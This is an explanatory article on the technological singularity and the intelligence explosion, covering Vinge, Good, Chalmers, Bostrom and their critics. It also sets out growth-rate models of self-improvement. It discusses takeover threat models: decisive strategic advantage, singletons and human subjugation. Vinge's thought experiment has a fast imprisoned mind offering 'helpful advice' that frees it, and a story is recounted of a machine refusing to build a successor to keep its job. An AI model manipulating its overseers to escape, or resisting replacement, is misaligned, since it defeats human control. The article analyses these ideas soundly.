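# The technological singularity and whether a superhuman intelligence would dominate

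## What the technological singularity means

The technological singularity is the creation, through technology, of intelligence greater than human, after which progress would speed up so much that our present models of the future would fail. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea in 1983 and published its best-known statement in 1993. People who discuss it usually mean artificial intelligence (AI), and they often conflate two claims that need separate evidence because either could be true without the other. The first is that machine intelligence, past a certain level, would improve itself explosively. The second is that an intelligence much greater than ours would outmanoeuvre or subjugate humans.

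### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does at zero. The earliest known use of the word for technology is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their known form. The passage does not discuss thinking machines. The word "singularity" may be Ulam's own, because he puts no quotation marks around the remark, though he quotes von Neumann directly on another subject just before it.

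The statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good was hopeful about this, and opened the paper by saying that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote him sometimes leave out that condition.

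Vinge first wrote about the singularity in a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) identifies the column as the first use of the word in its present technological sense, and Vinge lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Ulam had described accelerating change, but Vinge emphasized that nobody could see past the transition. Once humans create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who is sceptical of the whole idea, quotes this image in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

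Vinge (1993) worked the idea out ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium in Ohio. He defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality ...", and argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each solution has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can try out solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such trials much faster again would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals.

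Vinge built on von Neumann and Ulam by insisting that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity. Fast progress alone did not count. Without greater minds, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. By that standard, a century of cheap energy and cured diseases would not be a singularity if humans were still the most intelligent beings at the end of it. He also added a darker claim to Good's account, that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool.

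### Four routes, and two kinds of superhuman mind

AI was only one of the routes Vinge had in mind. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might wake up as a single greater mind. People might become so closely linked to computers that they would themselves count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. His notes for a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, kept these possibilities and added the aggressive success of "fine-grained distributed systems".

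Vinge grouped the interfaces and networks under the name intelligence amplification. In 1993 he thought this was probably an easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in humans. The route matters to the question of dominance because amplifying some people would divide humans from one another, rather than from a superhuman machine. Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer course, but he ended up unsure. He reports in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that one of his reviewers pointed out it could create "a rather sinister elite". Most later writing and most of the evidence concern the AI route.

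Vinge also distinguished two ways a mind could exceed ours. The first, weak superhumanity, is a human-like mind that runs much faster. To show what speed alone might do, he asked readers to imagine living under house arrest, with limited data access to the outside and masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner does a year of thinking in about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

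Strong superhumanity means a mind that is better in kind than a human one. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He expected that it would not, unless someone cleverly rewired the mind first. He admitted that he could not say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. His best guess, near the end of the essay, was that such minds would communicate much faster than speech or writing allows, and that parts of them could merge or make copies of themselves.

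The example shows that speed and quality are different things. It does not show that anything stands above humans as humans stand above dogs. A dog lacks language, writing and mathematics, and extra time will not supply them. Humans have all of these, and one could hold that a mind so equipped needs only more time and more memory to understand whatever there is to understand. On that view a very fast human-like mind would already be close to the top, and strong superhumanity would add little. Vinge took the opposite view, and complained that most speculation about superintelligence had only the fast human in mind. (A superintelligence, in the usual sense, is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.)

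### Rival meanings of the word

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" to mean several things. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted these uses into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one.

The school of accelerating change, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when new technologies will arrive. Kurzweil expects human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence around 2045, according to Shivam in *AI singularity explained*.

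Yudkowsky puts Vinge in a second school, the event horizon, named after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that smarter minds will make the future different in kind from anything we have experienced. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what those minds would do requires being as smart as they are. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it will move, you must play at its level. But a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict with some confidence that it will win. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence would dominate us likewise relies on being able to foresee the outcome without knowing the means. Vinge did not keep strictly to the strong claim, since he went on to sketch what the smarter minds would be like.

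The third school is Good's intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. This process surges to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

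Yudkowsky notes that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, some people extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts both the strong event horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the strong explosion, in which progress departs from the old trend once faster minds take over the work. Evidence for smooth exponential growth is therefore not evidence for a sudden runaway, although popular accounts often treat it as such.

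The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, similarly distinguishes a loose sense of the term, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences; a moderate sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion; and a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopts the moderate sense.

The strict sense rests on a short calculation. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor twice as fast. The first round takes two calendar years. The successor thinks at double speed, so the second round takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If each successor is also 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence passes every finite level within those four years. Chalmers grants that this is physically impossible,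 but he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so the process could still go a long way.

He also points out that the example's increases in speed and intelligence could happen independently. Machines that became faster but not more intelligent would have only Vinge's weak superhumanity.

None of Chalmers's senses of "singularity" quite matches Vinge's. A single generation of machines somewhat smarter than any human, with no runaway growth in intelligence afterwards, would meet Vinge's test of superhumanity but not Good's. The clearest usage reserves "technological singularity" for Vinge's event and "intelligence explosion" for Good's process, which may or may not follow from it.

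These differences matter for interpreting a claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said on a podcast in July 2026 that "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that the technology could now improve itself, which is close to Good's sense. Shivam points out that Altman had been more guarded in an essay the year before. In it, he described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build better ones that then do the same) and distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code with complete autonomy.

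In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. Clark (2026) quotes Vinge's definition in *Import AI 477*, but most of his evidence is that AI is speeding up software and science. Faster progress of this kind fits the loose sense of the term, but Vinge would also have required a mind greater than ours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives making such announcements had defined the term, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, objected that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity".

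### Three claims and four grades of dominance

The definitions do not establish whether a singularity will happen or what it would mean for people. The academic John Danaher divided these questions into three theses in a blog essay, *The Singularity* (2012), and treated each as a point on a scale.

Danaher's explosion thesis holds that each generation of AI will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. The next view down his scale is that AI will exceed human intelligence without a runaway increase. Further down are the views that AI will only equal human intelligence and that it will never reach that level. The unfriendliness thesis holds that a smarter-than-human AI would very probably have goals opposed to ours or act against them. The inevitability thesis holds that nobody can avoid the creation of such an AI. Danaher's confidence varied across the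 scale. He put the chance of AI that exceeds human intelligence at about 0.75 and declined to give a probability for the explosion.

The claim that a superior intelligence would dominate is distinct from these ideas. It concerns whether a machine would prevail, whereas unfriendliness concerns what the machine wants. A machine could be hostile but too weak to do harm, or benevolent and still run everything. Danaher separates intelligence from power, meaning the capacity to act in the real world. In the strong form of his inevitability thesis, any sufficiently intelligent AI automatically has the power to achieve its goals. In a weaker form, an unfriendly AI is coming but its makers can contain it. Evidence for an intelligence explosion does not show which form is correct.

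"Dominance" covers outcomes of very different gravity, which can be divided into four grades. Superiority at a task means doing a particular piece of work better than people do. Outmanoeuvring opponents means getting one's way against people who are trying to prevent it and may use any means they have. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. An actor that used such a lead could set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The gravest grade is the subjugation or displacement of humans, in which people lose control of their own affairs or lose their place in the world altogether.

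One grade does not necessarily lead to the next. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might leave people free. Humans might also gradually lose their place to many competing machines, none of which ever holds such an advantage.

AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Klainerman observes that it vastly surpasses its engineers at both games, and asks whether that makes it more intelligent than they are. Whatever the answer, AlphaZero has superiority at a task and none of the other grades of superiority. It beats people who have agreed to play by the rules. It has no plans about its engineers and no means of carrying any out. They chose the games, built the framework in which it learns, and can switch it off at any time.

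As of December 2026, AI systems have reached this first grade in far more than board games. Klainerman recounts that in September OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Shivam, Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code in the company's own products. Anthropic also reports that its models still have large gaps in judgement when choosing their own goals.

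## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

Several years before his best-known paper, Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He expected machines to take over every problem in science and technology, and thought this could end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

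The 1965 version defines an ultraintelligent machine in a way that implies it can design better machines than any human can. Chalmers spells out the next step. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. It can design a machine better than any that humans can design, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

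The first step is sound. The later steps also require each more intelligent machine to be a better designer than the last, and the argument doesn't establish how large the improvements would be. They could keep getting smaller and might never add up to much. Good only guessed at their size. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, it was fairly probable that they could make it ultraintelligent for double the cost, but he gave no basis for that figure.

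### Vinge's argument from speed, and Hanson's objections

Vinge argued for a runaway differently, by analogy with how human thought outpaces natural selection. In his view, faster minds would probably create still more intelligent ones, on a still shorter time scale. Developments that people had expected to be "a million years" away would likely arrive within a century.

Vinge's analogy with evolution is weaker in fields that depend on physical trials. Thought outpaced evolution because people can imagine a failure instead of dying of it. A faster mind would gain a similar advantage only where it can check its ideas by thinking or computing. It can check a proof or a program that way, but a new drug or crop still has to go through trials, and their length depends on how quickly bodies respond or plants grow. Vinge's argument therefore supports uneven acceleration better than general acceleration.

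Vinge also described how the runaway could fail to start. If engineers never automated the complex work of designing hardware, hardware progress would level off and leave people with very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought this would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify the argument on the Extropians email list. Vinge replied by reducing his thesis to two claims, neither of which mentions self-improvement or speed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The first is that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence. The second is that its existence would bring forms of progress that are qualitatively harder to understand than past advances.

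Vinge named three cases for planning purposes: an abrupt "hard" takeoff, a gradual "soft" takeoff, and no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise). Although he called betting on the outcome foolish, he ranked the possibilities. He put a very hard takeoff through fine-grained distributed systems first. In his second scenario, no singularity occurs because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of their software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a very gentle scenario in which humanity and its machines grow into something like a single organism.

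Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and saw two problems. First, progress sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years ending about a century ago, although the processors at the time, human brains, got no faster. Second, computer processors became enormously faster over the following century, but the rate of progress, as economists usually measure it, did not increase much.

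Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that progress depends on many factors and that computers might still be too weak to matter. If their total power became millions of times greater than humanity's, and their problem-solving methods were as good as ours, problem-solving ability might rise by a similar factor. Hanson answered that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at their usual rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario, though the world economy has never grown at anything like that rate.

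Hanson's history shows that processor speed alone does not set the pace of progress. It is weaker evidence about machines that do research themselves, because none did so in the period he described. But Damien Sullivan, also on the list, pointed out that engineers had for years used each generation of chips to design the next, which is a milder form of the same feedback loop. He saw no reason why taking the loop further should make growth explosive rather than exponential, as it had been so far.

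Hanson also criticized Yudkowsky's version of the calculation in which machines double their own speed at ever shorter intervals. He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time hardware took to double in performance, and he did not expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve that time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, not to be a technical argument for it. By then Hanson had given up on Vinge, who seemed to him to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", which was a fair reading of the two claims as Vinge had stated them.

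### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers gave the argument a form that people could attack premise by premise. He uses "AI" for machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

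1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is compatible with a far slower transition than Vinge had in mind.

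Hanson later objected that such a conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade and cultures keep developing, so humanity would eventually reach AI++ levels without any machines. Chalmers replied in 2012 that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which is enough for AI+ at best.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster.

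The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level minds but is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain ever more exactly is not extendible either. Chalmers thinks machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible.

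Chalmers supports the third premise, the explosion itself, by mathematical induction. He calls the first AI+ AI₁, its maker AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. If AI₁ makes AI₂, AI₂ makes AI₃, and so on, with each machine exceeding its maker by at least δ, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. Someone might object that many small steps need not add up to the distance between a human and a superintelligence. Chalmers answers by treating δ as a ratio, so that each machine is, for example, 1.1 times as intelligent as its maker.

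The argument now depends on the supposition about successors, which in turn depends on the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence.

### When the gains shrink

Chalmers himself describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains add up to 20 per cent, or about 21 per cent if each compounds on the one before. A machine could improve itself infinitely many times and end up only about a fifth more intelligent than it began. With constant gains of 10 per cent, it would double its intelligence in eight rounds and multiply it by a hundred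 in 49.

| Rounds of improvement | Constant gains of 10% | Gains that halve from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 121 | 116 |
| 4 | 146 | 120 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 121 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121 |

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) uses the same pattern and arrives at a higher limit. He writes that if each improvement is half the size of the last, the system will never more than double its intelligence. His figure assumes a first improvement of 50 per cent.

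How fast the gains shrink also matters. Suppose successive rounds of improvement raise intelligence by 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent, and so on, so that the tenth gain is a tenth of the first. Intelligence would then grow without limit, but it would take more than 600 rounds to double. Diminishing returns can therefore prevent an explosion without putting a ceiling on intelligence.

In a symposium on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Drew McDermott said that the problem of shrinking gains made the argument unsound. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude a series of such gains, because every machine must exceed its maker by at least δ. This reply keeps the induction valid but does not show that anyone could build the machines.

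Chalmers argues more directly. He expects a 10 per cent increase in intelligence to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a next increase of well over 10 per cent. Even among humans, he writes, a small difference in design ability can make a large difference to what people design. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

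The philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives the most detailed answer to this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He objects that Turing is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then, since they deny only that returns stay high through a long process of self-improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design computers. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they were much less able to design a computer. Nor is it obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, as the next step of self-improvement would require. These objections are convincing. The example shows that a gifted designer can achieve a great deal, but the thesis needs much more than that.

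As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if machines came close to the limits of clever design, they could still run faster and in greater numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Walsh disagrees about the value of speed. Adapting an example from Vinge, he argues that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to the idea that speed creates new kinds of ability, but it is weaker against Chalmers's case, because a mind that can already do science will do more of it if it has more time to think.

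At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, superteachers would produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, though nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the brain may bring diminishing returns. Defenders of Good's argument can say that machine design differs in this respect, since designers can replace the hardware, but they have to show it, because the two arguments have the same form.

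### An explosion without a measure of intelligence

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two capacities, which he calls G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in a system's G brings at least a proportional increase in its ability to create systems with G. H is some other capacity that people care about, and enough growth in G always brings some growth in H. If humans can create a system with more G than they have, the same induction applies. That system creates one with even more G, and so on, and H rises too.

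For example, G might be the ability to program and H some kind of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise would be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that even such a measure would capture something humans care about, and that they would also care about an explosion in it.

The restatement also shows more clearly how little an explosion would guarantee. Chalmers lists doing science, making weapons, taking over the world, bringing about peace and being happy as capacities that might explode. Most of these do not amplify themselves, so they would grow only as far as they are linked to something that does. Programming ability could explode, for example, without political skill doing the same. Chalmers replies that the link can be indirect, since a brilliant designer who lacks a skill might still design a system that has it. He considers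 the strength of such links an open question, but suspects that enough exist to make any explosion interesting.

Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation". Manifestation means that the systems actually use their ability to create better ones, and he thinks an explosion is most likely to fail at this point. People may decide not to build AI+, or may stop others from building it. AI+ systems may also decline to create successors. Good knew a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers adds that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create more intelligent machines might be enough if it came first, but other AI+ systems might be able to hold it back if it came later.

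Prinz (2013) claims in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* that the argument undermines itself. If the reasoning were right, he says, the singularity would already exist, and we would probably be living in a simulation made by superintelligent beings, who would destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers doubts that such beings would have much to fear from simulations, most of which they would leave running unobserved. He adds that our destruction would be a defeater, which his conclusion already allows for.

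### Bostrom's account of effort and difficulty

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom modelled the intelligence explosion as a rate of growth instead of a series of machines. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Doubling optimisation power therefore doubles the rate of growth, unless recalcitrance also doubles, in which case the rate stays the same.

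Bostrom expects the effort to improve a system to increase as a promising project attracts people and money. *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of his chapter, explains that the project then reaches a crossover, after which much of the effort comes from the system itself. Each gain in intelligence then adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom also expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, to fall. He concludes that a takeoff will probably be fast, lasting minutes, hours or days, or moderate, lasting months or years, though he does not exclude a slow one.

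Bostrom has five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that a system's intelligence would be easy to increase. Once engineers have emulated one brain, they should quickly find ways to simplify the emulation. They could give an AI system far more to read, up to the whole Library of Congress. They could run it on more hardware or faster hardware. A single software insight might be all that is missing. Finally, a system might become good enough at general reasoning to start working on its own design.

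Thorstad finds the first three plausible but sees no reason to expect improvements powerful and sustained enough to produce a superintelligence. He notes that humanity has had the Library of Congress all along and has made only limited progress with it. He treats the other two as restatements of the hope that an explosion will occur. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* similarly argued that spare hardware and unread text each give a system one boost, which developers may already have used up. On this view, the case for a fast takeoff has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power.

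The most extreme growth in Bostrom's account requires recalcitrance to fall as fast as intelligence rises. He uses history to support this assumption. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software, while the effort behind it stays about constant, then each further unit of capacity must take less effort than the last. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant.

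### Whether good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's evidence comes from the economics of research. The semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014, but doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as much research at the end of that period as at the start, an average increase of about 7 per cent a year. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 per cent.

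Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A natural reply is that machines may be better at fishing. Thorstad agrees that productivity is falling partly because researchers have more and more to learn before they can contribute, and that machines are good at storing knowledge. But he argues that the main cause lies in the problem itself, so it will affect machines too. Over many rounds of self-improvement, even a slow fall in productivity would add up to a large one.

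Falling productivity is one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt. Another is that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. It requires very fast growth to continue while intelligence increases by orders of magnitude, and such growth usually slows. A famous 1960 model of accelerating population growth implied an infinite number of people by 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Chalmers does not claim certainty. He writes that if there were even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That is a good reason to study the question, but it does not make the growth any more likely.

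Bottlenecks are another problem for the argument. If engineers can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time without limit, but cannot speed up the rest, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. A research programme that has to wait for mines, power stations and chip factories is limited in the same way. Even so, research that ran ten times faster would do a decade's work in a year, and the tenfold limit would disappear if someone found a way to do without the slow part.

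Thorstad also points to physical constraints. The best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of a typical atom, and new chip factories cost billions. Chalmers replies that foreseeable energy supplies should last for many generations of AI+, and that evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. Walsh agrees that there is no reason to place the limit near human level, but sees little reason to place it far above us either. He adds that some problems are too hard for any ordinary computer, however fast. Muehlhauser (2012), who defends the explosion, accepts that such problems probably exist but argues that machines could far surpass us without solving them.

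Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. In 1972 the best chip had 3,500 transistors, and in 2022 it had 114 billion, about 33 million times as many. Few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially. However, the comparison depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise in rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

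### The premise in dispute

Thorstad and Walsh can both accept Chalmers's first two premises. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. In 2016, Walsh expected them to surpass it within 30 or 40 years and thought that people might have to program much of the improvement "painfully ourselves". The dispute is about the third premise, specifically the proportionality thesis. In 2012, Chalmers called the thesis the key issue and said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to the symposium had focused on it.

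Both sides can use the semiconductor record, so it cannot settle the matter. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while the research needed for each doubling rose only eighteenfold. If chips had done the research themselves, and their ability as researchers had grown in step with their transistors, the research they supplied would have grown far faster than the research needed. If that ability had risen by only a fixed amount with each doubling, the research needed would eventually have exceeded what they could supply. Thorstad's figures measure what a fixed amount of research produces, and he says they are not a claim about how much research machines could supply. They refute Bostrom's picture of constant effort but do not show that a self-improving system would stall.

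Walsh argues that defenders of the singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. He considers this one of the strongest arguments against a singularity. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition did not improve deep learning. Researchers had to improve the learning algorithms themselves, which they found hard. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

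His example is now dated, because Claude writes most of the code in Anthropic's products, and so AI systems have gained some abilities since 2016 that their developers use to build AI. The distinction still matters, because writing code to a specification is a different skill from discovering a better way for machines to learn. Chalmers can avoid part of the objection by choosing the ability to design AI as his self-amplifying capacity G. Whether other kinds of intelligence improve themselves is then irrelevant, but he must still show that this ability grows proportionately as machines use it to improve their successors.

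Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special threshold. He thinks the usual reply, that humans are the only creatures able to design new intelligence, assumes its conclusion that we are intelligent enough to set off a runaway. Chalmers's account does not strictly need the threshold. A system well below human level could start the process if it were good enough at improving itself, and one well above human level might never start it if its gains shrank too quickly. Yudkowsky, one of the explosion's firmest defenders, likewise came to treat Good's claim as an open problem about growth rates, specifically how much more intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

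## Mathematical models of self-improvement

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who studied how machines can learn general rules from data, wrote Good's claim as an equation about growth rates and worked out what a runaway would require. People usually retell his model as a speed explosion, in which engineers at first double the speed of computers every two years. If AI systems take over the engineers' work, they work faster as computers get faster, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, as in Chalmers's calculation.

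The original version, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years and that the rate of this fall is proportional to the size of the computer science community. Developers spend a fixed sum each year on hardware that runs artificial computer scientists. Once these equal the human community, costs halve every two years. The same yearly sum then buys more hardware, which makes costs fall faster still.

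In these equations, the community becomes infinite on a definite date, however little the developers spend. If one year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community, that date is about 4.6 years away. It is about 11 years away with a tenth of that spending and about 21.5 years away with a hundredth, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

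Solomonoff warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations no longer hold, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. His weakest assumption was that the same amount of research would always halve costs in the same time. He noted that past progress had depended on radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits. Chip makers have since needed far more research for each doubling, so real progress would be slower than in his equations.

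The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that an explosion does not need speeds to double each round, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose the first round takes two years and the nth machine works n times as fast as the first. A thousand rounds would take about 15 years and a million about 29, and the total time grows without limit, so there is no explosion. If the nth machine works n² times as fast, infinitely many rounds fit into about 3.3 years. Whether an explosion occurs depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter, which is the focus of Ord's analysis.

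### The growth law and its exponent

Most recent models start from the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A measures an AI system's ability and dA/dt is the rate at which A grows. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r determines how much a better system speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of growth, and A grows exponentially. If r is less than 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is greater than 1, A passes every finite level before a fixed date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

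If a system starts at A = 1, with k = 1 per year and r = 1.3, A becomes infinite after 1/0.3 years, or about 3.3 years. With r = 0.8, A equals (1 + 0.2t)^5 after t years, so it is only about 13 after 3.3 years.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 2,154 |
| 3.3 | 12.6 | 27.1 | 4.6 million |
| 3⅓ | 12.9 | 28.0 | infinite |

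The three systems are much alike after a year, although one of them is growing toward infinity. It would be hard to tell them apart using rough measurements from that year.

The 1960 model that predicted an infinite human population in 2026 is an equation of this kind, with r = 2. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to two thousand years of data and dated the singularity to Friday 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). That date has passed without the population becoming infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an AI system's ability to become infinite either. The usual claim is that the curve could fit well over a large range of ability before something stops the process.

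Several recent models take the exponent from a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones's equation is dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where:

- A is the level of technology, which here means the quality of AI software.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it is below 1, doubling their number less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
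- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which economists call "fishing out".

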